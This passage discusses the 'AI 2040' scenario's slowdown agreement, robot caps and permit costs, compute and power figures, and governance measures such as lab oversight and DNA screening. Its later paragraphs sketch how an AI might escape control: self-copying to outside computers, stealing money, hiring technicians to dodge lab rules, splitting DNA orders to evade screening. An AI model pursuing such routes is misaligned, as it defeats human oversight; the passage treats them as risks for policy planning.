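In July 2026 the same group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040*, a scenario with a much slower takeoff. It is a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Around 2035, when AI matches top human experts at almost every task, they nearly stop making it smarter.

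The number of robots keeps growing under the agreement. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a mostly favourable review, quotes the rules: countries restrict AI-run industry to monitored special economic zones and let their production of robots and computing power grow no more than fourfold a year. By 2032 the United States has a limit of 80 million robots, and companies pay around $200,000 for a permit to own each one.

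Fourfold annual growth means doubling every six months, which is faster than most estimates for a whole robot economy. The number of robots can grow that fast while they are a small part of the economy, because existing factories supply everything else. Humanoid production has recently grown just as fast. If that trend continued, the world would make about 260 million humanoids in 2032, but Denain and Rivière doubt that it will last.

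The reviewer thought permits would cost more than $200,000, and Binder's assumptions support this. If a $30,000 robot replaced a $30-an-hour worker around the clock, it would earn back its price and a $200,000 permit in less than eleven months. Companies would bid much more than that for a permit if the robot lasted several years, unless wages fell or the robot often broke down.

The scenario also gives the United States computing power equal to 5 billion Nvidia H100 chips. At 500 watts each, 80 million robots would use 40 gigawatts, about 8% of the electricity the country generates today. Five billion H100s would use about seven times what it generates. Newer chips that did the same work with a tenth of the power would still use almost nine times as much as the robots. Inspectors trying to find secret AI projects would do better to look for chips than for robots.

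The agreement in *AI 2040* would create the conditions Davidson assumed, with about five years in which AI workers are abundant and as capable as top humans, but no AI is much smarter. Robots would therefore become widespread before superintelligence. Those AI workers might also develop nanotechnology before 2040, in which case the agreement would have delayed superintelligence but not nanotechnology.

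One reader with long experience of industrial sites thought the robots would arrive much later, because even folding sheet metal is very hard for a machine to learn and factories have to wait for permits and raw materials. This reader expected a major robotics company founded today to mature around 2040. A defender of the scenario replied that AI companies close to fully automating their own research are probably also close to having robots that can build power stations and mines. That may be true of the software, but it doesn't address the wait for permits and materials.

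### Preparing without knowing which route is open

Governments may have to act before anyone knows whether the direct route is possible. The measures below differ in how much they depend on the answer.

| Measure | Direct route | Robot phase first | Biology-only world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowing AI before superintelligence | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| Tracking robot production | Hardly helps | Gives years of warning | Gives years of warning |
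| Overseeing laboratories that AI directs | May give the only warning | Helps once the research begins | Helps against dangerous organisms |
| Screening DNA orders | Helps if the AI starts with cells or proteins | Helps if the AI starts with cells or proteins | Helps against dangerous organisms |

Slowing AI down is useful in every case, but enforcing a slowdown may depend on which route is open. Under *AI 2040*'s plan, the United States and China could each destroy the other's chips if the agreement collapsed. Limiting robots supports this threat, because a country with enough robots could quickly rebuild its chip factories. Nanotechnology that could make chips in a small, hidden factory would weaken the threat.

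Byrnes thinks monitoring large data centres would help only a little in any case. He expects that once someone discovers a better kind of AI, tens of thousands of people or groups will be able to train a superintelligence. In comments under the AI Futures Project's announcement, a reader therefore proposed severe penalties for spreading new AI research. A defender of the plan answered that such penalties would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another participant asked what would then stop the American and Chinese governments from secretly running superintelligences that both knew how to build. The scenario also describes a stricter alternative, Plan S, a nearly complete pause of unspecified length.

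International rules in 2026 are far from either plan. The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026) reports that all G20 countries endorsed the Carolina Principles on 2 September. Under these non-binding guidelines, governments would regulate AI sector by sector and avoid creating new bodies to do it. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* compares *AI 2040* to a fairy tale in which world leaders set aside politics and greed, but also mentions that China says it is speeding up work on a global organisation for AI cooperation.

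Limits on robots can probably wait longer than limits on AI. The reviewer of *AI 2040* suggests leaving them out of the main agreement for a year or two, because they would be the hardest part to negotiate. A limit per person would reduce China's lead in robots, a limit based on existing numbers would preserve it, and negotiators would also have to agree on what counts as a robot. Waiting makes sense if robots take years to multiply. Governments could start collecting robot production figures now at little cost, but a low number of robots would not prove that a superintelligence would be harmless.

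AI companies can also watch their own systems for attempts to steal money, copy themselves to outside computers or order unusual experiments. Byrnes's opponent thought such controls would work much better if an AI couldn't quickly free itself from human supply chains, because it could then lose everything in one failed attempt. On the direct route, the controls would have to stop the AI before it had a working builder. Whichever route is open, it is better to install them while AI is still too weak to get around them.

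Oversight would have to cover laboratories staffed by people as well as automated ones, because a superintelligence could avoid a rule for robot laboratories by hiring technicians. Laboratories could record which experiments an AI had planned and have an independent expert review any that involved self-copying machines or organisms. If governments followed the Carolina Principles, this oversight would go to the agencies that already regulate biology and chemistry, which may not have anyone looking for molecular machines.

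Checking is easier at DNA suppliers, since most laboratories buy their synthetic DNA instead of making it. Many suppliers already compare orders with the sequences of known dangerous organisms. They would have more trouble recognising a new machine whose parts resemble nothing in nature, especially if the AI ordered the parts from different companies. Screening also wouldn't catch anything like the Ottawa company's work on silicon, which uses no DNA.
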